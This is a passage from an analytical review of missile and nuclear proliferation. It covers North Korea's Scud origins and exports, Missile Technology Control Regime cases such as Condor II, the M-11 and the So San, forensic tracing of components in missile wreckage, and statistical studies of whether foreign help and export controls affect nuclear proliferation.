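Missiles leave different evidence from centrifuges. A Scud, the Soviet missile that many later ones were based on, is about 11 metres long and travels on its own launch truck, so satellites can spot it on parade. Its test flights are also very hard to hide. When a buyer fires one in a war, the wreckage often lands on the enemy's territory, where investigators can take it apart. But no missile supplier has opened its factories to inspectors as Libya opened its centrifuge stores, so outsiders know more about where the missiles went than about who made them.

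Most of these transfers were also deals between governments. The state itself was selling, so nobody had to deceive a licensing officer in Pyongyang or Beijing.

### How the Scud reached North Korea

The Scud B carries a one-tonne warhead about 300 kilometres. Soviet factories built thousands of them from the 1960s until about 1987, and Moscow supplied them to Egypt, Iraq, Libya, Syria and other friendly states. It refused to supply North Korea, according to *A History of Ballistic Missile Development in the DPRK* (Bermudez, 1999), the most detailed version of the usual account.

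North Korea first sought a missile from China, which began developing one with a 600-kilometre export version in 1976 but cancelled it in 1978 after the general who backed it lost his post. North Korea then turned to Egypt, which had fallen out with Moscow and owed North Korea for military help during the 1973 war with Israel. Egypt handed over a small number of Scuds and launch trucks, and the two countries agreed to work on copying the Scud.

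Nearly everyone accepts that this transfer took place, but estimates of its date span seven years. The Wisconsin Project's *North Korea's Nuclear-Capable Missiles* puts it in 1976 and Bermudez in 1979 or 1980. Wertz and Lewis, in the 2024 edition of *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program*, prefer 1982 or 1983. The CIA's *Egypt* (1988), a secret assessment released in 2021, gives 1983. The date matters because North Korea first launched Scuds in April 1984. If the CIA was right, North Korean engineers had about a year to take apart an unfamiliar missile and build another.

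In Bermudez's account, the engineers kept the Egyptian missiles as models instead of firing them. They had prototypes by early 1984 and launched six that year, three of which failed. Bermudez thinks the prototypes had North Korean airframes and fuel tanks but engines and guidance systems from original Soviet missiles. Slow production began in 1985, and by 1987–88 the factories were probably making eight to ten missiles a month.

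Wertz and Lewis report that Egypt sent North Korea only two missiles, which could not have supplied engines for six test flights. Either Egypt sent more, or North Korea was already making engines or getting them elsewhere.

### Copies or Soviet stock?

In *The DPRK Missile Show*, the German rocket engineers Schmucker and Schiller (2010) argue that North Korea never copied the Scud. They start from the number of test flights. Germany flew its V-2 about 400 times before declaring it ready for use, early Soviet and American programmes needed about 100 flights for each type, and even experienced designers still need at least a dozen. North Korea flew only a handful before exporting missiles that worked, so Schmucker and Schiller infer that somebody else had already done the testing.

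They also point to physical evidence. Photographs of Scuds found on a North Korean ship in 2002 show Cyrillic markings and serial numbers that follow the Soviet pattern. In 1999 Indian authorities searched another North Korean ship, the Kuwolsan, and found a drawing of a Scud that gave the exact Soviet figure for engine thrust. The timing also looks suspicious, because Soviet production ended in about 1987, just as North Korea began deliveries to Iran.

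Schiller (2019), in *The Scope of Foreign Assistance to North Korea's Missile Program*, concludes that North Korea's Scuds came from Soviet stocks. To copy the system, North Korea would also have had to copy its support vehicles, some of which carried complicated equipment. A typical Warsaw Pact brigade with six Scud launchers had more than 300 of these vehicles. Iraq tried to copy the Scud in the 1980s but could not make many of the parts, and the substitutes it ordered from Germany looked different from the originals. Schiller cites a report that Moscow supplied North Korea with about 240 Scuds, of which about 100 went on to Iran.

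Bermudez rejects Soviet involvement in North Korea's early programme because relations with Moscow were poor until Kim Il Sung's visit in May 1984. This argument is weaker against Soviet deliveries later in the decade, when he himself thinks North Korea obtained some Soviet components and technology. He also relies heavily on interviews with unnamed sources, which nobody else can check.

Still, some customers' experiences count against the German argument. The United Arab Emirates bought 25 missiles in 1989, disliked their quality and put them straight into storage. North Korea apparently never fixed the serious guidance problems in Syria's longer-range Scuds, and Syria turned to China for replacements. Old Soviet missiles could have failed too, but these complaints seem more typical of a new manufacturer's products. A factory that used Soviet parts or worked from Soviet drawings could have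 produced the Cyrillic markings, so they are good evidence of where a part or design came from but weaker evidence of where the missile was assembled.

The same disagreement applies to the later models. In 1990 North Korea tested a Scud with a 500-kilometre range. Bermudez explains it as a modest modification, with a lighter warhead and an airframe of special steel imported from the Soviet Union. Schiller points out that a Soviet factory had flight-tested a 500-kilometre Scud in the 1960s. The larger Nodong followed in 1993, and its engine matches one in a drawing from a Russian textbook used to train Iranian engineers. Schiller thinks the design is Soviet, but says that nobody can be sure whether North Korea received whole missiles or fitted old Soviet engines into bodies of its own.

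North Korea tried to hire Russian missile specialists. In October 1992, authorities at a Moscow airport stopped a group of them from flying to Pyongyang. Many were from the design bureau that developed the Scud. Schiller estimates that about 60 were trying to leave and that ten had visited earlier that year. Their contribution, if any, is unknown.

North Korea's intercontinental missile flights in 2017 made it harder to believe that the country could do little by itself. Schiller had called the North Korean missile threat "largely a bluff" in a study for the RAND Corporation, quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Political Rocketry*. Schiller now attributes the progress partly to renewed outside help, and the missile analyst Michael Elleman also thought the new engine, a variant of the Soviet RD-250, was probably imported. A US official replied that intelligence suggested North Korea could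 make such engines itself. Wertz and Lewis note that Ukraine arrested two North Koreans in 2011 for seeking secret rocket-engine information from an employee of the bureau associated with the RD-250. The arrests show that North Korea sought help there, but they don't establish that it received any.

The most plausible account falls between the two camps. North Korea assembled missiles from both imported and local parts, and the local share grew. Public evidence does not show the exact mix in 1987, which matters because the two camps' accounts have different implications for export controls. If the Soviet Union was supplying the missiles, it could have ended the trade by changing its policy. But if the few samples from Egypt were enough for North Korea to build its own, then one small transfer created a new supplier that the Soviet Union could not shut down.

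### Who bought North Korea's missiles

Iran was the most important customer. In June 1987 it signed a $500 million arms deal that included 90 to 100 Scuds, which arrived between that July and the following February. Iran could use the missiles regardless of who had built them, and in 1988 it fired about 77 of them at Iraqi cities in 52 days, including 61 at Baghdad.

The evidence for other sales varies a great deal.

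| Buyer | What it received | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Scuds from 1987, longer-range Scuds from 1991, and Nodongs | Strong: wartime launches, satellite observation of a 1991 test, and public displays |
| Pakistan | Nodongs, which it calls Ghauri | Strong on the missile, which Pakistan has shown publicly; weak on the price |
| Syria | Longer-range Scuds from 1991, with launchers and help to build factories | Strong that it bought them; weak on the number |
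| Yemen | 15 Scuds in December 2002, after at least one earlier delivery | Strong: a naval boarding party found them, and Yemen admitted the purchase |
| Egypt | Missile kits, parts and production technology | Fairly strong, from declassified intelligence |
| Libya | Parts and technology, and possibly complete missiles | Mixed: accounts disagree about complete missiles |
| Vietnam | A small number of longer-range Scuds in 1998 or 1999 | Weak: a press report |

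Bermudez estimates that North Korea sent Syria about 60 missiles and 12 launchers, while the Wisconsin Project's *North Korea Missile Milestones* gives 24 missiles and 20 launchers for 1991 and 1992. Pakistan may have obtained its Nodong missiles partly in exchange for centrifuge technology, in a suspected deal involving Khan's laboratory.

*Ballistic Trajectory* (Pollack 2011) is the best attempt to count the whole trade in ballistic missiles. The US Congressional Research Service publishes yearly estimates of arms deliveries, rounded to the nearest ten and grouped into four-year periods. Pollack compared successive editions to infer the probable year of most deliveries. He treated missiles from unnamed "other" suppliers as North Korean, since no other country in that category seemed to be exporting them. By this count, developing countries received roughly 1,200 ballistic missiles between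 1987 and 2009, and more than 40 per cent of them, or about 500, came from North Korea. That figure is at the top of Bermudez's separate estimate of 300 to 500, which covers North Korean exports up to the end of 1999.

More than 80 per cent of North Korea's missile deliveries came before 1994. Pollack finds falling demand a more persuasive explanation for the decline than controls. Iran and Pakistan had bought production technology as well as missiles, and were learning to make their own. Egypt and Syria were moving from buying complete missiles to buying parts. Smaller buyers had as many missiles as they wanted, and the 1991 Gulf War had made aircraft, cruise missiles and missile defences look more useful. Pressure from the United States on its Arab allies also contributed to the decline.

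Seizures show a similar pattern. Interceptions of North Korean missile parts peaked between 1996 and 2000, when recorded deliveries of whole missiles were lowest. Intercepted ships are not a random sample, because governments searched harder over time and North Korea adapted. But after 2000, missile seizures fell while seizures of North Korea's other weapons rose sharply, and better smuggling alone would not explain that difference.

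A fall in missile sales can mean that proliferation has gone further, because buyers may have learned from what they bought. Iran learned from its missile purchases, as it had with centrifuges, and modified the Nodong into the Ghadr, which first flew in 2004 and has a range of 1,600 kilometres. 38 North's *North Korea-Iran Missile Cooperation* (2016) draws on interviews with Russian and Ukrainian specialists who had worked in Iran and who described North Korea's cooperation there as isolated rather than comprehensive.

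### The regime that was supposed to stop this

Category I, the strictest category of the Missile Technology Control Regime, covers complete systems that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, along with their main subsystems, such as engines and guidance sets. A fairly simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kilograms. Members have more discretion over Category II, which covers other components, materials and test equipment, as well as some less capable complete systems.

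Members consider how far a missile would fly with a lighter warhead, so a seller can't avoid Category I by quoting a short range with a heavy one. A missile that carries 800 kilograms for 290 kilometres would fly more than 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram warhead, so it belongs in Category I. This rule caused much of the dispute over China's missile sales to Pakistan.

The regime is an informal understanding, so it has no penalties. In 1990 the United States passed a law requiring sanctions on foreign companies that trade in listed missile technology, even when their governments are outside the regime. The sanctions are much heavier for Category I transfers than for Category II.

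North Korea, Iran and Pakistan have never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime. China has promised to follow parts of the regime's guidelines but is not a member. The regime therefore restrained nearly every industrial supplier of Scuds except North Korea, which was the most willing to sell. By Pollack's count, North Korea provided almost two-thirds of the complete ballistic missiles delivered worldwide after 1993.

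Pollack nevertheless credits the regime, together with China's promises, with reducing the range and sophistication of the missiles that developing countries could buy, citing political scientist Dinshaw Mistry's study of the regime, *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003). Buyers could still get liquid-fuelled Scuds, which are awkward to maintain and operate. Mistry also argued that supplier controls were not enough and proposed additions such as flight-test bans and regional missile-free zones. The analyst Dennis Gormley thinks the controls made cruise missiles a more promising route than ballistic ones. Pollack accepts this for countries trying to build missiles, but less so for those buying them complete.

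### Condor II, which never flew

Argentina's air force began developing the Condor II after the country lost the 1982 Falklands war to Britain. Egypt joined in about 1983, and Iraq provided much of the money. They planned a two-stage missile with a range of up to about 1,000 kilometres, more than three times that of a Scud B. Egypt called its version the Vector. Iraq's version would have weighed about 4.8 tonnes and carried some 350 kilograms, according to *Badr-2000*, a profile from the Federation of American Scientists. With a heavier warhead, it would still have been well inside Category I.

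None of the three partners could build such a missile alone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that Consen, a group of companies based in Zug, Switzerland, oversaw the project and that the West German firm Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm supplied most of the technical expertise. The main ingredient of the solid fuel was ammonium perchlorate, and the CIA found that Egypt could not make enough of it at adequate quality. Egypt probably could not make the special steel for the motor cases either. A West German firm was to supply a machine for mixing fuel, and a French company had provided a stand for testing rocket motors.

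In April 1988 the CIA expected Argentina to reach full production of the Condor II missile by 1990, and Egypt within two years after that. It thought Western restrictions would probably delay Egypt's missile efforts but not end them. Western technology had helped the Condor II advance over the previous 18 months, which included the first year of the Missile Technology Control Regime, so the controls did not take effect at once.

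The project then collapsed as its funding arrangement broke down and the regime made foreign expertise harder to obtain, according to NTI. Argentina had returned to civilian government, but the air force still controlled the missile. President Carlos Menem cancelled the contract with Consen in August 1990 and had officially ended the programme by that November, although FAS describes a struggle with the air force that continued into 1991. The United States offered computer and nuclear technology in return for ending the project. By 1993 Argentina could expect better access to American technology, and the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the Condor II had never flown.

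Within a few years, Argentina's missile project lost funding and came under export restrictions, President Menem wanted it gone, and the United States made an attractive offer. We can't tell how much each of these contributed to the project's end. The restrictions probably worked mainly because they came while the missile still depended on European companies. If Argentina had already been making its own fuel and guidance systems, Menem would have had to dismantle a working production line against the air force's wishes.

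Egypt and Iraq, the other partners, did not give up missiles when the Condor II failed. Both could still obtain versions of the Scud, a less capable missile. Bermudez reports that Egypt attached more importance to North Korea's longer-range Scud after the failure. President Hosni Mubarak visited Pyongyang in May 1990, and Egypt received components and technology. Iraq had already extended the range of its Soviet Scuds to about 600 kilometres, enough to hit Tehran.

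### The M-11s, which arrived anyway

China's M-11 is a solid-fuelled missile that is quicker to prepare for launch than a Scud. China maintained that the M-11 fell outside the missile regime's guidelines because its range was slightly less than 300 kilometres with its standard warhead of about 800 kilograms. The United States replied that the missile would fly farther with a lighter warhead.

In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for transferring M-11 technology to Pakistan. It lifted them in March 1992, after China promised to observe the guidelines. That September President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of F-16 fighters to Taiwan, which angered China. American intelligence agencies reportedly concluded that complete M-11s began arriving in Pakistan late that year. Some analysts suspect that China was retaliating for the F-16 sale.

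The State Department imposed new sanctions in August 1993, but only for Category II transfers. It said it lacked enough evidence that China had delivered whole missiles, although press reports described more than 30 in crates at an air base near Sargodha. A finding that China had delivered them would have required the heavier Category I sanctions. American companies were already losing satellite sales to China under the lighter ones, and critics accused the government of demanding an unreasonable standard of proof to avoid a larger trade dispute.

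In October 1994 China agreed not to export missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. China thereby accepted the American method of deciding which missiles counted, and the United States again lifted its sanctions. The agreement did not require Pakistan to return anything it had already received. In September 1999 a public US intelligence estimate stated that Pakistan had M-11s. The next year China promised more broadly not to help other countries develop nuclear-capable missiles, and the United States waived sanctions for past help to Pakistan.

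American pressure changed what China promised and may have limited later sales of complete missiles, but it did not stop the technology from spreading inside Pakistan. Pollack cites US intelligence reporting from around 2010 that Chinese organisations were still helping Pakistan's missile programme, possibly with work related to the solid-fuelled missiles Pakistan had acquired in the early 1990s.

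The M-11 was much harder to stop than the Condor II. China already had a finished missile and did not need parts from companies in member countries. Pakistan feared India, and no one there comparable to Menem opposed the purchase. Washington could offer Argentina's new government things it badly wanted, whereas sanctions on China also hurt American exporters. These differences fit the outcomes fairly well, but two cases are too few to show which was decisive.

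### The So San, which sailed on

In early December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped the So San, a North Korean cargo ship, in international waters near Yemen. American intelligence had been following the ship. The boarding party found 15 undeclared Scud missiles under sacks of cement. It looked like the kind of shipment that governments had been trying to catch.

The So San was flying no flag, which gave the Spanish grounds to board it and check its nationality, but not to keep its cargo. Yemen said the missiles were a legitimate purchase for its army. No treaty or UN resolution at the time prohibited North Korea from selling them or Yemen from buying them, and the Missile Technology Control Regime bound neither country. The White House announced that it had "no clear authority to seize the shipment", and the ship continued to Yemen.

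The United States also had a political reason, because it wanted Yemen's cooperation against al-Qaeda. According to Pollack, Yemen's foreign minister said his country had bought the missiles two or three years earlier and did not intend to buy more. Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, said Yemen's president had described the shipment as the last of a group and had promised not to pass the missiles on.

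Better intelligence or a faster patrol boat would not have stopped the So San's delivery. Partly because of that case, the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to intercept such cargoes, but Pollack sees no meaningful change in missile deliveries afterwards. The UN Security Council did not ban North Korean missile exports until October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and only then would the same shipment have been illegal.

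### Reading the wreckage

Wreckage has become an increasingly important source of evidence since 2006. Investigators first examine how a missile or drone was built, because the diameter of the body, the layout of the valves, the welds and the paint can identify the design. Then they open the electronics and read the markings on the chips, which usually include the maker's name, a part number and a production date code. The manufacturer can sometimes use these markings to find the distributor that bought the batch.

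In December 2012 North Korea put a satellite into orbit, and South Korea recovered the rocket's first stage from the sea. Schiller reports that it contained parts from Britain, Switzerland, the United States, China and the former Soviet Union, including pieces of dismantled Scuds. Schiller takes this as evidence that North Korea had very limited manufacturing ability. Even so, its reliance on foreign parts did not prevent it from building a rocket that could reach orbit.

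In Yemen, the main problem was telling new missiles from old ones. Yemen's army had owned Soviet and North Korean Scuds before the civil war, and the Houthi movement captured some of them. In 2017 the Houthis fired missiles into Saudi Arabia that flew much farther than those Scuds could. A UN panel of experts inspected the remains from two attacks, in July and November, and found design features matching Iran's Qiam missile. In January 2018 the panel concluded that the missiles were of Iranian origin and had entered Yemen after the arms embargo of 2015. It found that Iran had failed to take the necessary steps to prevent the transfer, but did not find that the Iranian government had shipped the missiles.

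Seizures revealed part of the supply route. In July 2025 US Central Command announced that Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis had intercepted more than 750 tonnes of Iranian munitions and equipment, including hundreds of missiles. As with the BBC China, the share that got through cannot be worked out from the amount seized.

The war in Ukraine has produced far more wreckage. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component. Most came from American companies, and at least 80 kinds were subject to US export controls. Also in 2022, Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons in war zones, documented more than 500 components in Iranian drones that Russia had used. Of these, 82 per cent came from companies based in the United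 States.

*North Korea*, a profile from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists the short-range KN-23 and KN-25 missiles among the weapons North Korea has sold to Russia. A monitoring group of 11 governments reported in May 2025 that North Korea had sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles during 2024.

Conflict Armament Research took apart a North Korean missile that struck Kharkiv on 2 January 2024 and found more than 290 foreign electronic components, from 26 companies in eight countries and territories. About three-quarters carried American brands. From the date codes, the investigators calculated that North Korea could not have assembled the missile before March 2023, so it was not old Soviet stock. North Korea had therefore obtained recent chips despite some of the strictest sanctions in the world, built them into a missile and delivered it to the front within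 about ten months.

The largest figure comes from Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, who said that the 549 drones and missiles Russia launched on one night in October 2025 contained 102,785 foreign-made components, an average of 187 each. Nobody could have collected that many parts in a day, so Ukraine's government must have multiplied the number of weapons of each type by the parts found in earlier examples. The figure's accuracy therefore depends on how well those examples represent the weapons launched that night.

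Comparing these counts does not show that the leak is growing, because they measure different things. RUSI counted kinds of component across many weapons, Conflict Armament Research counted the components in a single missile, and Zelensky's figure covers every piece in one night's attack. One model of chip used in all 549 weapons would add one to a count like RUSI's and at least 549 to a count like Zelensky's.

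An American brand on a chip does not prove that an American company broke the law. The company may have made the chip in Malaysia and sold it to a distributor in Hong Kong years before anyone restricted it. Many of these chips also go into cars and household appliances and need no licence for most destinations. Some may be counterfeits. To establish diversion, investigators need the sales records for the chip's batch, and these often stop at a distributor that has closed or will not answer.

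A date code is better evidence because it rules out stockpiling from before that date. If the date is later than the relevant restriction, somebody got the part to the weapons maker while the restriction was in force. The wreckage of a working missile also shows that its maker could use what it bought, which a crate of centrifuge parts could not show about Libya. But wreckage does not show how many missiles the factory would have built with unlimited access to chips. Russian and North Korean production records could show this, but neither government has released them.

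## Comparisons across countries: whether outside help and supply controls made a difference

Inspection files and missile wreckage show what a country bought and built. To judge a control, we also need to know what the country would have built if it could have bought more or less, which no single case can show. Political scientists have tried to estimate this by comparing countries that received foreign nuclear help with countries that did not. Their results conflict, partly because so few countries have built a nuclear weapon.

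### Help from other governments

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, assembled data on every country for every year from 1945 to 2000. He recorded whether each had ever received "sensitive" help from another state, meaning help to design or build a weapon, a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or help to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Reprocessing extracts plutonium, the other bomb material, from used reactor fuel. Help with ordinary reactors or missiles did not count. He found that twelve countries had received sensitive help.

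Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in that period, and three of them received help from another country. France built Israel a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. The Soviet Union gave China parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants. China later gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, a weapon design and enrichment technology, and Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was working.

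Kroenig analysed the data with a Cox proportional-hazards model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies a country's small chance of getting the bomb in any given year. The coefficient for sensitive help was 2.09, so recipients were about eight times (*e*^2.09) as likely to get it in a given year as countries without such help, after adjusting for wealth, industry, military rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade. The standard error is large, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28 times.

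Industrial capacity had a bigger effect. Countries that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity were about 31 times as likely to get nuclear weapons as other countries.

The result for foreign help depends on China, Israel and Pakistan. The effect remained statistically significant when Kroenig removed any one of them, but not when he removed any two. He says in a note that this is unsurprising, since only one country would then have both received help and built a weapon. That is fair, but it means that the dataset's 5,901 observations include only three such countries.

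### How selection can mislead

Countries that want nuclear weapons look for foreign help, and most other countries don't. Suppose that 20 out of 100 countries want nuclear weapons, and that 40 per cent of those 20 get them whether or not they receive help.

| Invented countries | Received help | Got the bomb | No help | Got the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 that want the bomb | 15 | 6 (40%) | 5 | 2 (40%) |
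| 80 that do not | 5 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| All 100 | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 2 (2.5%) |

In the bottom row, countries that received help are 12 times as likely to get the bomb as countries that did not, but this difference comes entirely from which countries asked for help.

Kroenig tried to address this by looking only at the 18 countries that had weapons programmes. The estimated effect fell by almost half, to about 4.4 times, with a 95 per cent range from barely above 1 to about 17. When he matched recipients with non-recipients similar in wealth, industry, alliances and the other measured factors, the estimate rose to nearly 13 times. But he could not match on how badly a government wanted the bomb, because he had no measure of it. Even among the 18 countries, the governments that wanted it most may have looked hardest for help.

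Suppliers also choose whom to help. Kroenig's other research found that states tend to give sensitive help to countries that share an enemy with them. Such countries have an extra reason to want a bomb, so comparing them with countries that got no help would exaggerate the effect of help. But Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, points out that the countries that ask for help are often those least able to use it, which would make help look less useful than it is.

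The coding adds more uncertainty. Kroenig lists Pakistan, Taiwan and Brazil as recipients of reprocessing help. All three also appear on a list of cases from the 1970s in which American pressure wholly or partly stopped such exports, or forced stricter safeguards on them. Both descriptions can be true because the variable is yes-or-no, so a half-finished plant counts the same as a working one. Kroenig also describes Egypt as a country that wanted the bomb and could not find a supplier, but his data count it as a recipient of French help from 1980.

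Kroenig's data mostly leave out theft and smuggling. He names France and China as Pakistan's suppliers, so his data exclude the centrifuge designs that Khan stole in the Netherlands and the parts that Pakistan's agents bought from European companies. His estimate therefore concerns what governments knowingly gave or sold. It suggests that withholding such help was worthwhile, but doesn't show how well export controls worked against buyers who lied.

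### Reactors and cooperation agreements

Most nuclear trade is for civilian purposes. Governments sign agreements to share reactors, fuel, training or research, and critics have long feared that these would also spread weapons. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries with more civilian cooperation agreements were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He argued that civilian programmes train physicists and engineers, which makes a weapons programme easier to start. A leader facing a new threat might then try for a bomb that would otherwise have seemed out of reach.

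By contrast, when Kroenig added a variable for foreign help in building a research or power reactor, recipients were if anything less likely to get the bomb. He suggested that the NPT's bargain, in which countries give up weapons in exchange for civilian technology, might be working.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) is the fullest reply to Fuhrmann. Miller noticed that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. He therefore counted reactors instead of agreements, and compared countries' yearly chances of starting a weapons programme between 1954 and 2000.

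The answer changed with the definition of an energy programme. Countries with a working power reactor started weapons programmes in 0.17 per cent of years, and other countries in 0.25 per cent. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, the figures became 0.51 per cent for countries with an energy programme and 0.20 per cent for those without. These percentages represent very few events. In the second comparison, countries started about four weapons programmes in 780 country-years with an energy programme and about eleven in 5,418 without one.

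Richer and more industrial countries are more likely to have both reactors and the means to build weapons. After Miller accounted for wealth and industry, countries with a reactor working or under construction had about 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Energy programmes had a negative estimated effect in seven of his nine main models, but the effect was not clearly different from zero in any of the nine.

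Nuclear energy programmes did not obviously help countries finish a bomb either. Of the seventeen countries that have pursued a bomb since 1954, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, as did three of the eight without. North Korea, which is hard to classify, is counted among those without. With so few cases, moving it to the other group changes the success rates substantially, to 50 per cent with an energy programme and about 29 per cent without.

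Miller's explanation is that civilian trade helps a country technically but also gives outsiders a way to detect and punish a weapons programme. A civilian programme gives foreign intelligence agencies reactors and named scientists to watch, and it usually brings inspectors. It also makes sanctions more painful, because most power reactors need imported fuel or parts and nearly all the suppliers belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Miller admits that his tests could miss a real effect, because both reactors and weapons programmes are rare. The tests give little support to a large effect, but a modest one remains possible.

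### Centrifuges without imports

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former science adviser at the US State Department, doubts that controls can keep centrifuges from anyone for long. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) reviewed centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly every state could now make a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials.

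He gives more of the history in a chapter for *Moving Beyond Pretense*, a 2014 collection edited by Sokolski. Engineers in the Soviet Union, including German and Austrian prisoners of war, perfected a simple centrifuge in 1953. When the prisoners went home in 1956, they took the design with them. West Germany hired two of them, and Dutch engineers learned the basic ideas from another at a conference. In 1958 the United States commissioned Gernot Zippe, one of the former prisoners, to reproduce the machine, and had published his reports by 1960.

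The United States had been trying to stop the spread of centrifuges before this. In 1954 it prevented a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2015). After Zippe's reports came out, American officials persuaded Western research programmes to keep their work secret, but by then libraries around the world had the basic design. Israel, France and China began programmes within about a year, and Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil followed by 1979. Almost all of these programmes started from Zippe's reports.

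Kemp counts 17 of 20 countries as having begun with small, simple machines that export restrictions do not effectively cover. Fourteen of those countries made the machines good enough for weapons work without foreign help (thirteen, according to Peter Jenkins's summary of Kemp's journal article). Groups of 10 to 20 engineers have built prototypes in one or two years. A plant of such machines uses little electricity and fits in an ordinary building, so foreign intelligence agencies may not notice it.

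Kemp argues that if almost anyone can make the machine, governments should worry more about why a country wants a bomb. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he recommended reducing the threats that make countries feel they need nuclear weapons and making the weapons a source of shame instead of prestige. Five years earlier, Kroenig had drawn nearly the opposite lesson, urging scholars to focus more on which countries could build weapons and less on which ones wanted them. They may disagree partly because of timing, since Kroenig's three successful recipients began receiving help between 1958 and 1974, and Kemp thinks the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s.

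### Objections to Kemp

Kemp counts only the twenty countries that succeeded in acquiring centrifuges, so his list cannot show how often countries fail. Many of those that built them without outside help, such as Sweden, Italy and Japan, also had strong engineering industries. Kemp supports his claim about developing countries with a study of what a centrifuge requires, but that is a judgement about what those countries could do, and few of them have tried to build one.

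Countries that worked from Zippe's reports count here as having had no foreign help because nobody came to teach them, though they did use foreign knowledge. This makes their achievement less impressive, but it doesn't strengthen the case for controls, because no government can recall a report that has been public since 1960.

A more serious difficulty is that several of the programmes that most alarmed Western governments used foreign supply. Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea all used the designs that Khan stole, and German engineers helped Iraq and South Africa. Kemp replies that Pakistan and Iran already had programmes, which would almost certainly have succeeded if left alone. Albright and Hinderstein reached the opposite conclusion about Iran. Iran's struggles with its centrifuges in the 1990s could mean that it needed help, or that Khan had sold it a bad design.

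Building a centrifuge is also only one step towards a weapon. Pakistan is the only country whose first bomb used uranium from centrifuges, and it had stolen designs, European parts and Chinese help. No country has yet made its first bomb with home-made basic centrifuges. Kemp would probably answer that most of the countries able to do so never wanted to, and the historical record is not enough to settle the question.

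Kemp does not propose to abolish controls. According to Jenkins, he accepts that they force countries to develop the machine themselves and spend time fixing its faults, and that they can prevent countries from getting the best machines. This is a reason to expect controls to cause delay, and to have another policy ready when the delay ends.

### Why a design is not enough

The best-known account of tacit knowledge in weapons work is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They argue that bomb design depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that some of the ability to do it could be lost if designers stopped working and trained no successors, even if the documents survived.

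Pakistan's trouble with centrifuges shows what a stolen design can leave out. Any spinning tube bends and shakes at certain speeds. A short rotor can stay below the first of these speeds, but Khan's stolen design joined several tubes with flexible bellows into a longer rotor that had to pass through one without breaking. Montgomery describes the plans as incomplete and inaccurate, and they did not explain why Urenco's engineers had chosen particular materials or tolerances. Pakistan had been planning a simpler machine with a single short rotor, and it had to redo its enrichment plans when it switched to Khan's design.

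Kemp estimates that Pakistan needed six years to complete its design, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simple machines themselves. If so, the theft may have slowed Pakistan down, though its bomb programme still worked. But the comparison has the same selection problem as Kroenig's. Pakistan had less industry than many of the countries behind the two-year average, and might have been slow with a simple machine too.

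North Korea made better use of Khan's technology. It chose the more advanced P-2 centrifuge and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. But the technology did not speed up its first nuclear test, in 2006, because that bomb used plutonium rather than enriched uranium.

The political scientists Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Unclear Physics* (2016), attribute much of the failure of weapons programmes to bad management. Montgomery concludes from this research that governments built around one ruler seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than others but succeed less often. Pakistan's programme succeeded even though its plutonium and uranium projects competed and almost nobody supervised Khan, so poor management slows a programme but need not stop it. Libya, where inspectors found centrifuge parts still in their boxes, is a clearer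 case of failure.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq is a harder test than Libya of the idea that foreign equipment brings capability, because it made a larger effort and had better help. Italy began helping Iraq with reprocessing in 1976. The nuclear programme centred on Iraq's main reactor, Osiraq, until Israel bombed it in 1981, and Iraq then turned to enriching uranium.

Over the next ten years Iraq tried gas centrifuges, lasers and two chemical methods, but none produced highly enriched uranium. It finally settled on electromagnetic separation, which sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field that bends the path of the lighter ones more sharply. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and then turned to cheaper ones. Iraq's choice of it suggests that its work on the other methods had gone badly.

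Iraq's failures are striking because it had foreign expertise. Kemp identifies only two countries, Iraq and South Africa, where outside help with centrifuges was both technically sound and early enough to bring a useful capability closer. Experienced German engineers provided that help in both cases. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had no dual-use list until 1992, so controls were fairly weak while Iraq was struggling and can explain only part of its trouble.

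Researchers disagree about how close Iraq came to building a nuclear weapon. Miller, relying on earlier work by Braut-Hegghammer, thinks it was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon when the programme ended after the 1991 Gulf War. Kemp told MIT News that Iraq was "possibly" one of the countries held back by its own political and bureaucratic institutions. These views are compatible if Iraq was slowly overcoming its problems, but they differ on whether it would have finished, and the programme ended before that could be settled.

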